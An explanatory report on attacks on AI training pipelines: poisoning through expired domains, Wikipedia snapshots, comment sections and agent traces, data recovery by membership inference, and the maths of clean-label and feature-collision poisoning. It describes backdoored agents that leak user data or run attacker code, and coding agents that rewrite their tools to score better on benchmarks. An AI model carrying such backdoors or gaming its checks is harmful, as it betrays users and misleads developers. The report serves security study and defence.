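# Training-data poisoning and training-data recovery: attacks on AI systems during development

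## What are these attacks, and why is the development stage exposed?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Training-data poisoning and training-data recovery are two families of attack that exploit this dependence on examples. In a poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. In a recovery attack, someone uses the model, or information exchanged during its training, to work out what data it was trained on. In computer security terms, poisoning breaks the model's integrity, because the model no longer behaves as its developers intended, while recovery breaks the confidentiality of the data.

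Data poisoning and data recovery are both older than today's AI systems. The first known poisoning attack dates to 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Data recovery grew out of statistics, where the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that publishing enough aggregate figures can reveal the individual records behind them. Both attacks are possible because individual training examples leave traces in whatever a developer computes from them.

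### An average as a model

The average of a list of numbers is about the simplest model there is. If the training data is 4, 6, 8 and 10, the model is 7.

An attacker who can add one number to the list can raise the average from 7 to 10 by adding 22, which brings the total from 28 to 50 and the count from four to five. The formula and the four original numbers stay the same. The attacker can also choose the new average. To move the average of *n* numbers from *m* to a target *t*, the attacker adds (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*, which here is 5 × 10 − 4 × 7 = 22.

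The attack is harder when the list is long or the developer rejects implausible entries. If the list held a thousand numbers averaging 7, adding 22 would raise the average by only about 0.015. Raising it to 10 with a single entry would take 3,010, which anyone glancing at the data would notice. In the four-number list, a developer who refused every entry above 12 would keep the attacker's one addition from raising the average above 8. It takes experiments to find out whether large AI models dilute bad data the way an average does, since a model with billions of adjustable numbers has room to learn a rare pattern separately from everything else.

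The example also works in reverse. Someone who knows that the list has four entries, that three of them are 4, 6 and 8, and that the published average is 7 can work out the missing entry without opening the list. The four entries must add up to 28 and the three known ones add up to 18, so the missing one is 10. In a weaker version of the attack, the attacker only learns whether a particular number was in the data. Without the 10, the average of the other three would have been 6, so a published average of 7 shows that the 10 was included.

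The attack depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who knows only the 4 and the 6 can work out that the other two numbers add up to 18, but not what each one is. Rounding also limits the attack. If the owner publishes the average as a whole number, an attacker who knows three of the numbers can tell only that the fourth could be anywhere from 8 to 12. (Differential privacy blurs results in a similar way by using random noise, with a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the outcome of training.) Vassilev and colleagues describe research on neural networks that assumes the attacker knows every record but one. That may sound far-fetched, but testers like such worst cases because a system that withstands a very well-informed attacker should also withstand a poorly informed one.

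### From raw data to a finished model

The averaging model has one adjustable number, but a modern AI model can have hundreds of billions. These numbers, called parameters or weights, determine the model's output for any input, and training is the process of setting them. Training requires a measure of error called the loss, which is high when the model does badly on an example and low when it does well. It also requires the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises or falls as that parameter increases slightly.

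The average is the result of such a process. If the single parameter is *m* and the loss on a number *x* is the squared distance (*x* − *m*)², the gradient is 2(*m* − *x*). Training starts with a guess of *m* = 5. The average gradient over 4, 6, 8 and 10 is then −4, so the loss falls as *m* rises. If each step moves *m* against the gradient by a quarter of the gradient's size, *m* goes from 5 to 6, then to 6.5, then to 6.75, and approaches 7. Adding 22 to the data changes the average gradient at 7 from zero to −6, so training raises *m* further, towards 10.

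Large neural networks learn by the same kind of repeated correction. Each example's gradient adjusts the parameters, so the final parameters depend on all the examples, including poisoned ones. Most examples leave only a faint trace, but some leave a stronger one, partly because high accuracy requires some memorisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman showing that models must memorise some training labels to come close to the best achievable performance.

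Developers build a model in a series of steps called the training pipeline. For a large language model, a system that generates text, companies first collect text from a wide range of public internet sources, in quantities that no staff could read. Vassilev and colleagues quote an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the best use of the computing power devoted to training it. Automated tools then filter the text, discarding duplicates, spam and other unwanted material.

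The next step is pretraining, the first and by far the largest round of learning. The model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token, and its loss is low if it gave high probability to the token that follows. The result is a base model, which can continue a text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests.

Post-training shapes that behaviour with much smaller, carefully chosen datasets. The NIST taxonomy uses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as an example. The developers first trained the base model on examples of the answers they wanted an assistant to give. They then collected human judgements of which answers were better, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model generated answers, and the developers adjusted its parameters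 to make answers that the reward model scored highly more likely. After post-training, developers test the model and often return to an earlier step based on the results.

Pretraining uses so much data that people can inspect only a small fraction of it. Post-training uses little enough data to check more closely, but each example has more influence on how the model behaves toward users, and developers often rely on large numbers of outside contributors for the data.

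Vassilev and colleagues note that with generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build applications on it. Many products may rest on one base model, so a flaw that enters early can affect many of them. The firms behind those products may never have seen the model's training data.

### Why development systems are worth attacking

A production system serves users, while a non-production system serves the people who build or test the software. In AI development, non-production systems include data stores, labelling tools and the computer clusters used for training. Most software companies keep their valuable data in production. Programmers test a new banking application on invented customer records, for example, so a break-in to the test environment yields little of interest. Companies therefore concentrate their defences on production.

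Ordinary software keeps its sensitive data in production. Machine learning tends to move that data into development, because a model that is to recognise real fraud or real tumours generally has to learn from real transactions or scans. OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats*, part of an open security guide under the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, lists this first among seven peculiarities of AI development environments. It also finds that ISO 27002, a widely used international security standard, doesn't fully address the problem. The standard's rule on separating development from production suits ordinary software, but AI teams also need to restrict access within the development environment.

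Several other peculiarities on the list concern access to that data. Development teams run a lot of outside software, such as data-cleaning libraries or entire training frameworks, and a malicious component may be able to read or alter the training set. Some projects also cross organisational boundaries by design. In federated learning, for instance, hospitals or phones train a shared model while each keeps its own records. No single break-in exposes all the data, but more participants have a chance to interfere. Training data is a target for tampering as well as theft, because whoever changes it can change the model.

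The division between the two kinds of system has exceptions. Some services keep training on what their users do, so their production systems also handle training data. Developers also use synthetic data, which may contain nothing private.

A recent break-in involved both kinds of data. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that Fireworks AI, which runs AI infrastructure for more than 10,000 customers, had two intrusions in October 2026. In the second, the attackers went through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, reached its development machines and ran their own program there. They obtained datasets as well as internal and billing information. One affected customer was Notion, which makes workspace software. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the first data found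 to be affected, on 2 November, were synthetic test material. On 8 November, Notion learned that the intruders had also reached real transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant, which it had used for a feature that classifies how customers use AI. The incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces, and most of the affected transcripts had no label linking them to a person or workspace.

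This was ordinary theft. The reports describe neither poisoning nor any attempt to infer data from a model. But they show that attackers can get into development machines through a supplier, and that real conversations can be stored in the same company's systems as test data.

### When the attacks take place

Poisoning has to happen before or during training, although its effects appear only once the model is in use. Recovery targets the data used in development, but attackers usually attempt it later, against the finished model. OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview* describes two ways to get at the same records. An attacker can break into the database during development, or can wait for the release, feed a person's data to the model and study the details of its output for signs that the person was in the training set. The second technique, called membership inference, requires no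 break-in.

Good security during development therefore cannot fully prevent training data from leaking. A company may encrypt its data store, vet its staff and delete the records after training, but some of those records may still be recoverable from the model it sells to the public. Vassilev and colleagues note that this applies even to training methods that use cryptography to keep the data hidden throughout the computation. Such methods protect the data during training but do not stop the finished model from leaking it.

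### How NIST and OWASP classify them

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge of the system. Poisoning belongs to the training stage. It counts as an integrity violation when it changes the model's answers in ways the attacker chose, and as an availability breakdown when it damages performance so broadly that the model becomes useless. Recovery falls mostly at the deployment stage. It is classed as a "privacy compromise" because specialists in this field tend to say "privacy" where other security specialists say "confidentiality".

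OWASP AI Exchange sorts attacks by whether they aim to disclose, deceive or disrupt. Training-data recovery is a form of disclosure, while poisoning is meant to deceive or disrupt. OWASP also ranks the risks to applications built on language models. The third version of that ranking came out on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in a model's input, came first. Disclosure of sensitive information came second, and data and model poisoning ranked lower, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The ranking is a rough guide to what worries practitioners, not to how often attacks succeed, and its disclosure category includes many leaks that don't involve training data.

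### What an attacker may have to work with

Experiments on these attacks differ widely in what they assume the attacker can know and do, and a result means little without that information. The weakest assumption is query access, where the attacker can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, as any customer can. One service may return only a verdict ("fraud" or "not fraud"), another may add a confidence score, and some language models report the probability of each token, which gives an attacker far more information. Researchers call an attack black-box when the attacker has little or nothing beyond such queries. Vassilev and colleagues consider these attacks the most practical.

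An attacker who can read a model's weights has more power. Anyone can read the weights of an open-weight model, because its developer has published them for download, and a thief can read those of a stolen model. The attacker can then inspect the model's internal calculations and run it as often as they like. OWASP AI Exchange points out that an attacker with a private copy also avoids the operator's query limits and the monitoring that might catch a suspicious series of queries. In the strictest sense, a white-box attack assumes complete knowledge, including the training data and training settings. Grey-box attacks assume partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights.

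A participant in federated learning may see the training updates. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, and the participants train it on their own records and return updates, which the server combines. The records stay with the participants, but the updates can reveal them. Suppose the server in the averaging example sends out *m* = 5, and a participant holding one private number returns the gradient −10. Since the gradient equals 2(5 − *x*), the server can solve for *x* and get 10. Recovering the data is harder if the participant combines many records before replying, and harder still if noise is added. OWASP AI Exchange nevertheless warns that a dishonest central party can manipulate the shared model to isolate a participant's data, so federated learning by itself does not protect participants from the organisation running it.

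To poison a model, an attacker must be able to add or change training data, and this ability, too, is usually partial. For example, an attacker may be able to submit a file to a malware-detection service, while the service decides whether to label it harmful. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning under this restriction "clean-label" and consider the restriction realistic. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. After planting a backdoor through the training data, the attacker still needs a way to get the trigger into the released model's input, though for a public chatbot an ordinary user account may be enough.

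## How does an attacker get corrupted data into a training pipeline?

An attacker with more access to the training pipeline generally has more control over what ends up in the training set, and fewer filters to get past. Anyone can publish a web page, but far fewer people can label examples for an AI company, and fewer still can log in to its training cluster.

### Public web pages

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change some of the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider with little money could do that to datasets in use. It identifies two weaknesses, one in datasets made of links and one in snapshots of Wikipedia.

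A large image dataset is often a list of web links with captions, because copying the images would raise copyright, privacy and storage problems. Each user of the dataset downloads the images from those links. If the picture behind a link changes after the curators made the list, later users get the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call attacks that exploit this "split-view poisoning". The simplest way to carry one out is to buy a domain whose registration has lapsed, because the new owner controls what every link to that domain returns.

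The researchers priced the expired domains in ten datasets. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each, which is roughly 40,000 images in LAION-400M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much smaller and older set of celebrity faces. New datasets were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release in August 2022, expired domains costing under $1,000 in total already accounted for 0.1% of its images.

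Buying expired domains only works as an attack if people still download the images they hosted. To check, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, one in every 400,000, and trained an image-recognition model on it. They couldn't change the captions, so they had to replace images whose existing captions suited the attack. The attack still made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A second version, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe, worked more than 90% of the time.

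An attacker can easily edit a Wikipedia page, but volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes. Developers, however, train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals, and a snapshot preserves whatever was on the page when the copying process reached it. When Carlini and colleagues studied that process, it worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore use the previous snapshot to predict, usually to within half an hour, when the next one would reach a given article.

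An attacker has to edit an article shortly before the snapshot captures it, because an earlier edit is likely to be reverted first. The researchers calculated from 18 months of public edit history, without making any edits themselves, that well-timed malicious edits would have got into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The figure for the other languages they examined ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, depending on the language. They expect that rate limits and bans would stop anyone from poisoning so much of the encyclopedia, though a targeted attack would need to poison far less of it.

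Dataset maintainers have partly closed the first gap. They can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that users can discard altered files. After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three later datasets still lacked hashes at release. Checking also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hash.

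Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia snapshots copy articles in random order, or be held back until moderators had reviewed recent edits. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikimedia adopted either change.

### Comments and advertisements on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a way into that much larger body of text: comment sections, where an attacker can add words to pages that belong to someone else. A comment has to survive several steps to end up in a training set. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities:

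P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

"Injectable" means that the page has a comment section, and "captured" means that the comment is still there after software has reduced the page to plain text. The filtering consists of three steps, so the whole chain looks like this:

| Step | Share that survives | Left from 100,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
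| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages. The overall rate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, which is twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues set the attacker's target at 250 documents because an earlier experiment planted a backdoor with that many. At 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the training set takes 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts. That is a lot for a person but not for automated posting software.

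That number could be far too high or far too low. It assumes an attacker who tries pages at random, and most pages have no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 attempts. But many sites restrict who can post. In the researchers' survey of comment platforms, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the overall rate would fall to 0.03% and the number of random attempts would rise to about 820,000.

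Graf and colleagues simulated the injections to avoid harming real websites. They replaced existing comments in saved pages with their own text and ran the pages through the software behind Dolma 3. They tested the posting step separately, on their own copies of the blogging system WordPress. The estimate therefore doesn't account for moderators, spam filters or bot checks. The sample also contained only pages that Common Crawl had already visited, whereas a real attack would work only if Common Crawl visited the page again after the attacker posted. Companies' private filters may remove more or less than Dolma 3's.

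Some developers add another step, in which a language model rewrites web text in cleaner prose before training. When the researchers did this to poisoned pages that had passed every filter, 65.3% kept a claim that one company or product was better than another, but only 6.7% kept the trigger for a backdoor. At that rate, 250 working backdoor documents would take about 2.8 million random attempts. Comment sections look better suited to spreading opinions than to planting backdoors, at least against developers who rewrite their data. (In separate training runs, text of the opinionated kind did shift small models' preferences between brands.)

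Advertisements failed as a route into training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million automatically filled advertising slots on pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser fills later. Loading 10,000 pages in a full browser filled most of the slots, but mainly with embedded frames whose contents never become part of the page's own text. None of the text that did appear came from advertisers.

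Corrupting pretraining data is useful to an attacker because later training doesn't reliably remove the effects. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) reports a backdoor, planted through pretraining data, that survived clean post-training and made the finished model run an attacker's commands.

### Labellers and user feedback

A dishonest labeller controls less data than a web author, but that data is used later in training. When a company asks outside workers which of two answers is better, a worker can consistently favour answers with a chosen feature. The reward model then learns to score that feature highly, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model to produce it. The worker controls the label but not the text, the reverse of a clean-label attack. Workers who write example answers have more direct control.

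Asking several people to judge each example reduces the share of labels that saboteurs can decide. Suppose 5% of judges are saboteurs and the company assigns examples at random. With one judge per example, saboteurs decide 5% of the labels. With three judges and a majority vote, they form a majority with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The protection is weaker in practice because honest judges often disagree, which lets a single saboteur cast the deciding vote. It is weaker still if judges can choose which examples they judge.

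Users may need only an account to rate a chatbot's answers, and one person can open many accounts. But users generally can't tell whether the company will train on a given rating, and the company can throw out ratings from accounts with unusual activity.

### Environments that agents learn from

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking through a website or calling a software tool. To train one cheaply, developers often have a strong model (the teacher) attempt many tasks, record what it sees and does at each step, and train a smaller model (the student) on these records, called traces. The teacher may use web pages and tools that outsiders control. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could poison the traces through these pages and tools, without editing the dataset directly.

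The attack starts with prompt injection. Hidden instructions in a page or a tool's output tell the teacher model to send the user's information to the attacker's server, and the teacher follows them. If the developer keeps that trace in the training data, the student model learns to do the same whenever the instructions appear. Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, which affects one session, this attack changes the model that the developer releases.

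The researchers tested the attack on τ-Bench, where agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and WebArena, where they navigate websites. In the customer-service setting, a compromised logging tool produced 200 of the 4,000 samples. In the web setting, one model wrote a goal to fit what the teacher had done, and another kept only the traces that made sense for their goal. Despite this quality control, 1,242 poisoned samples got into a dataset of about 54,000.

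After training, the student models carried out the malicious action in 100% of the customer-service tests and about 92% of the web tests. The same injection had worked 17% and 41% of the time, respectively, before any such training, and the poisoning accounts for the increase. The models' task success rate on τ-Bench also rose from 22.6% to 43.8%, so a developer who watched only that number would have concluded that training had gone well.

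Boisvert and colleagues controlled the environments and could decide how often the teacher encountered the injection, so their experiment doesn't show how many real websites an attacker would have to compromise to poison the same share of traces. It also suggests that screening the traces afterwards is unreliable. The best of four screening models caught 69% of the poisoned web traces, and each of the others caught less than 7%.

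Attackers can also poison benchmarks, because some coding agents rewrite their own tools to score better on them. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes one poisoned benchmark that led agents to adopt an unsafe way of loading data files when a safe one would have sufficed. Another, meant to make agents write backdoors into other people's code, was hard to get working on all three agent platforms, and neither of the two models tested came to insert the backdoor by default.

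### Third-party datasets and models

Developers download many of their datasets and starting models from public repositories, where attackers can also publish. An attacker who does so can write the poisoned examples directly instead of hoping that a crawler or a teacher model will pick them up.

Boisvert and colleagues tested this route on the same two tasks and found a sharp threshold. On τ-Bench, adding 40 poisoned samples to a set of 4,000 had no effect. With 80 samples, the agent leaked data in 1% of tests, and with 100, in 97%. On WebArena, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with 454 poisoned samples, about 1% of the data.

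A developer who downloads a poisoned model never sees the bad examples it was trained on. To test whether further training would remove a backdoor, the researchers poisoned models at rates of 25% and 50%, then trained them on clean data. The backdoor still worked in more than 90% of τ-Bench tests and in every WebArena test. Such heavy poisoning makes this a hard test, but it is realistic because a malicious publisher who controls the whole training set has no reason to use less.

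The trigger can be the kind of code a model is given, not just a suspicious word. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration by the security company AISLE, a model correctly repairs flaws in ordinary software. When the code comes from the core of the Linux operating system, the model makes the repair but also adds a harmless extra line. The code's style and file names act as the trigger, so a search for an odd phrase would find nothing.

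Microsoft's security staff examined this supply chain for coding agents in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can compromise post-training and lead an agent to run an attacker's code. This is more serious than a wrong answer from a chatbot, because coding agents routinely run commands on their users' machines. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a two-phase attack on the same kind of agent. The first phase trains the model on examples from a collection of about 15,000 coding tasks, and the second applies reinforcement learning to 100 to 200 tasks. The evaluation covers three programs that turn a model into a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex and Pi) and checks whether the model still performs well on clean tasks.

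A malicious publisher can also plant a backdoor in a model without training it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers created a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. The technique is called Lazarus, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). It isn't strictly data poisoning, because no training data changes, but anyone who downloads the model faces the same problem. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can detect the unusual weights. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026) reports that the company had not seen the technique in real attacks.

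### Insiders and intruders

An employee who can edit the training set can add corrupted data directly, without using a crawler, a labelling job or a teacher model. The employee may also be able to make the edit after the last filter, so that no filter removes it. By contrast, in the HALFLIFE estimate, only 134 of 100,000 crawled pages would carry a comment into the training set.

An intruder with stolen credentials may be able to alter training data, but permission to read data doesn't always include permission to change it. The people who broke into Fireworks AI in October 2026 obtained datasets, which requires only read access. To poison a model, they would have had to alter data that a future training run would use, without the change showing up in logs or in a comparison with a backup. An intruder could also poison a model by tampering with the data-cleaning software.

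### What has happened outside the laboratory

Some people who object to how AI companies use the web have openly started poisoning campaigns. In 2026, a project called Poison Fountain asked website owners to link to a supply of subtly faulty code so that AI companies' crawlers would collect it. The Reddit forum r/poison is a similar effort. These campaigns are only attempts at poisoning, because the material still has to get through extraction and filtering like any other web text. To show that a campaign had an effect, someone would have to trace its material into a finished model, for instance by showing that the model repeats errors that appear nowhere else.

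Nightshade, a tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, has been available to artists since early 2024. It makes small changes to an image that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on it. A request for a dog might eventually produce a cat. The researchers demonstrated this on models they trained themselves. Artists who post altered pictures generally can't find out whether a company collected them, or whether enough survived processing to affect a model.

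A chatbot that repeats a planted falsehood may have learned it in training, or it may have found it in a web search while answering, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the false page went up after the model's training ended, training can't be the cause. Switching off search can also help identify the source. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a search result, and removing the page may fix the problem. If the claim remains, training data is a more likely source, though models also make things up without an attacker's help.

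Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used their domain-buying attack. In a dataset whose original images they still had, they found one domain that had a new owner and returned different images. The owner was a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they examined a sample of the domains with altered images and found nothing malicious. Their last copy of that dataset dated from August 2022, so they couldn't have detected later attacks.

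Attackers have reached the systems companies use to build software and run AI. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security vendor NSFOCUS, describes a self-spreading program called Miasma that hit Microsoft's code repositories on 5 June 2026. A developer opened a contaminated project folder, and 73 repositories went offline within 105 seconds. Everyday AI programming tools were among the programs that set it off. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intruders who broke into exposed AI systems, stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency. These accounts concern code, credentials and computing power rather than training data. A thief who wants money profits sooner from a stolen password or a hijacked machine than from a corrupted model.

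At least one case of sabotage by an insider is public. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training on a research project. The company said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large language models. It did not accuse the intern of altering training data.

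## How do corrupted examples change what a model learns?

Once corrupted examples are in the training set, the attacker usually has no further control over training. The developer chooses the model, the loss and the training settings, and the examples affect the model only through the loss that training reduces. The attacker therefore has to predict how the examples will change a model that someone else trains.

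### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Researchers describe this situation as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Write *C* for the clean data, *P* for the poison and θ for the model's parameters. The developer solves the inner problem:

θ(*P*) = the θ that minimises the training loss on *C* and *P* together

The attacker solves the outer problem:

choose *P* to minimise *A*(θ(*P*))

Here *A* is the attacker's loss, which is low when the finished model does what the attacker wants. The attacker usually works within limits, such as a maximum number of examples or a maximum change to each image.

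When the model is the average of 4, 6, 8 and 10, the inner problem has a formula. An attacker who wants an average of 10 can set *A* to the average's squared distance from 10 and find that adding 22 to the data brings *A* to zero. A neural network has no such formula. To learn how changing one pixel of a poisoned image would change the finished model, the attacker would have to trace the effect through every step of training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) calls this intractable for deep networks. It estimates that even MetaPoison, an earlier method that follows only a couple of training steps, needed computation equal to 8,893 passes through the training data.

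The attacker's loss function depends on the attack's aim. An attacker who wants to degrade the model in general wants high error on ordinary inputs, which is the opposite of what the developer wants. An attacker who wants one chosen error seeks a low loss on a particular input paired with the wrong answer. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, points out that both sides are then minimising a loss, and their goals can be compatible. The same is true of a backdoor, where the attacker wants a chosen answer whenever the trigger is present and normal behaviour otherwise.

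### How far one example moves a model

Statisticians have a shortcut for estimating the effect of one example without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. Take a model trained on *n* examples, and give one example *z* a small extra weight ε in the training loss. The best parameters then shift at the rate

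dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

The last part, ∇*L*(*z*, θ), is the gradient of the loss on *z*. It gives the direction of parameter change that makes the model worse on *z*, and the minus sign reverses it because training makes the model better on *z*. *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss on the training data curves as the parameters move. Where the loss curves sharply, even a small move makes the model much worse on the existing data, which limits how far *z* can shift the parameters. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, accounts for this by shrinking the shift in those directions and enlarging it in directions where the loss curves only slightly.

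The average provides a check on the formula. At *m* = 7, the gradient of the loss on 22 is 2(7 − 22) = −30, and the second derivative of the loss is 2, so the formula gives a rate of 30 ÷ 2 = 15. Adding 22 to a list of four numbers gives it a weight of 1/4, so the predicted shift is 3.75, while the true shift is 3. In a list of a thousand numbers, the predicted shift is 0.015 and the true shift is 0.01499. The formula is exact only for a vanishingly small weight, so it works best when one example is a small part of the data.

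An attacker cares more about a particular prediction than about the parameters. Multiplying the parameter shift by the gradient of the loss on a test input gives the approximate effect of *z* on that loss. The attacker can also calculate which small change to *z* would raise the test loss fastest, and use the result to design a poisoned example.

The derivation assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters and that the loss is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. Neural networks satisfy neither assumption. Koh and Liang found that the formula's predictions closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a small neural network that hadn't finished training, the correlation was still 0.86. But *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning research, cites later work in which influence functions did not capture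 well how modern deep networks depend on their data. The formula is more useful for explaining why examples differ in influence than for predicting what a large model will do.

### Lowering accuracy in general

The simplest poison is an ordinary example with the wrong label. Suppose a classifier has to separate class A, with training values 1, 2 and 3, from class B, with 7, 8 and 9. It calculates the mean of each class, 2 and 8, and puts the boundary midway between them, at 5. If an attacker adds three points at 10 and labels them A, the mean of class A rises to 36 ÷ 6 = 6, and the boundary moves to 7. The classifier then puts an input of 6.5 in class A instead of class B.

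| Points added | Mean of A | Mean of B | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| One at 10, labelled A | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Three at 10, labelled A | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| One at 24, labelled B | 2 | 12 | 7 |

The poisoned classifier still puts 10 in class B, so it gets all three of the attacker's examples wrong. The examples moved the boundary anyway, because this model can only shift its one boundary and can't treat 10 as an exception. The last row of the table shows that the attacker doesn't need a false label. A single correctly labeled class B point at 24 pulls the mean of B far enough away to move the boundary to 7. A check for extreme values would catch this point, but a check of the labels would not.

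An attacker can do more damage by adjusting a mislabelled example than by flipping labels at random. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that separates two classes with the widest gap it can. They trained it on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. They then took one image from the class under attack, gave it the other label and added it to the training set. They adjusted its pixels step by step, each time in the direction that most increased the error on a separate set of images. During the attack, a mislabelled 7 straightened at the bottom and looked more like a 1.

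In the runs Biggio and colleagues show, that one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the effect of the flipped label alone. Error rose further as they added more poisoned images, though results varied a lot from run to run. The training set was tiny, and they assumed that the attacker knew all of it. They acknowledge that this is generally unrealistic and suggest that a real attacker could use similar data from another source.

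An attacker who degrades a model's general performance risks discovery, because a developer who tests the model will see its accuracy fall and may look for the cause.

### Causing one chosen error

An attacker can make a model misclassify one chosen input while barely changing its overall accuracy. The easy way is to add that input to the training data with the wrong label, since a large network can memorise it. Anyone who checks the labels can catch this, so researchers turned to poisoned examples with correct labels.

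Koh and Liang used influence functions to make such poison for a model that tells dogs from fish. They froze a large image-recognition network and retrained only its last layer, on 1,800 images. By changing one training image too slightly for a person to notice, they could flip the model's answer on 57% of the 591 test images it had been getting right. With ten altered images, they could flip all but one. The changes tended to be in directions in which the training data varied little, where the curvature of the loss, given by the Hessian, is low. Ambiguous images were especially effective, including one that contained both a dog and a fish.

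Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, reached 100% on the same task with a different technique, called feature collision. The early layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer classifies the features. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call a certain fish a dog. The attacker starts with a picture of a dog, *b*, and looks for an image *x* that minimises

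‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

where *t* is the fish and *f* gives the features. The first term makes the poison resemble the fish inside the network, and the second keeps it looking like the original dog to a person. The number β sets the balance between them. A human labeller correctly marks the result as a dog. When the last layer learns to put those features on the dog side of its boundary, it tends to take the nearby fish along.

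Shafahi and colleagues tried this on 1,099 test images, using one poisoned image for each, and it worked every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. They warn that the task favoured the attack, because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit every example.

The attack became much harder when the researchers retrained every layer. The early layers changed until the poisoned image no longer had the features of the target, and the decision boundary barely moved. In response, they blended a faint copy of the target into each of about 50 poisoned images, and the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time.

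Geiping and colleagues dropped the idea of matching features and matched gradients instead. Training responds to an example only through its gradient. If the poisoned images, with their correct labels, produce the same gradient as the target would with the wrong label, then each step that improves the model on the poison also pushes it towards the chosen error. In symbols, the attacker wants

∇*L*(target, wrong label) ≈ average of ∇*L*(poisoned image, correct label)

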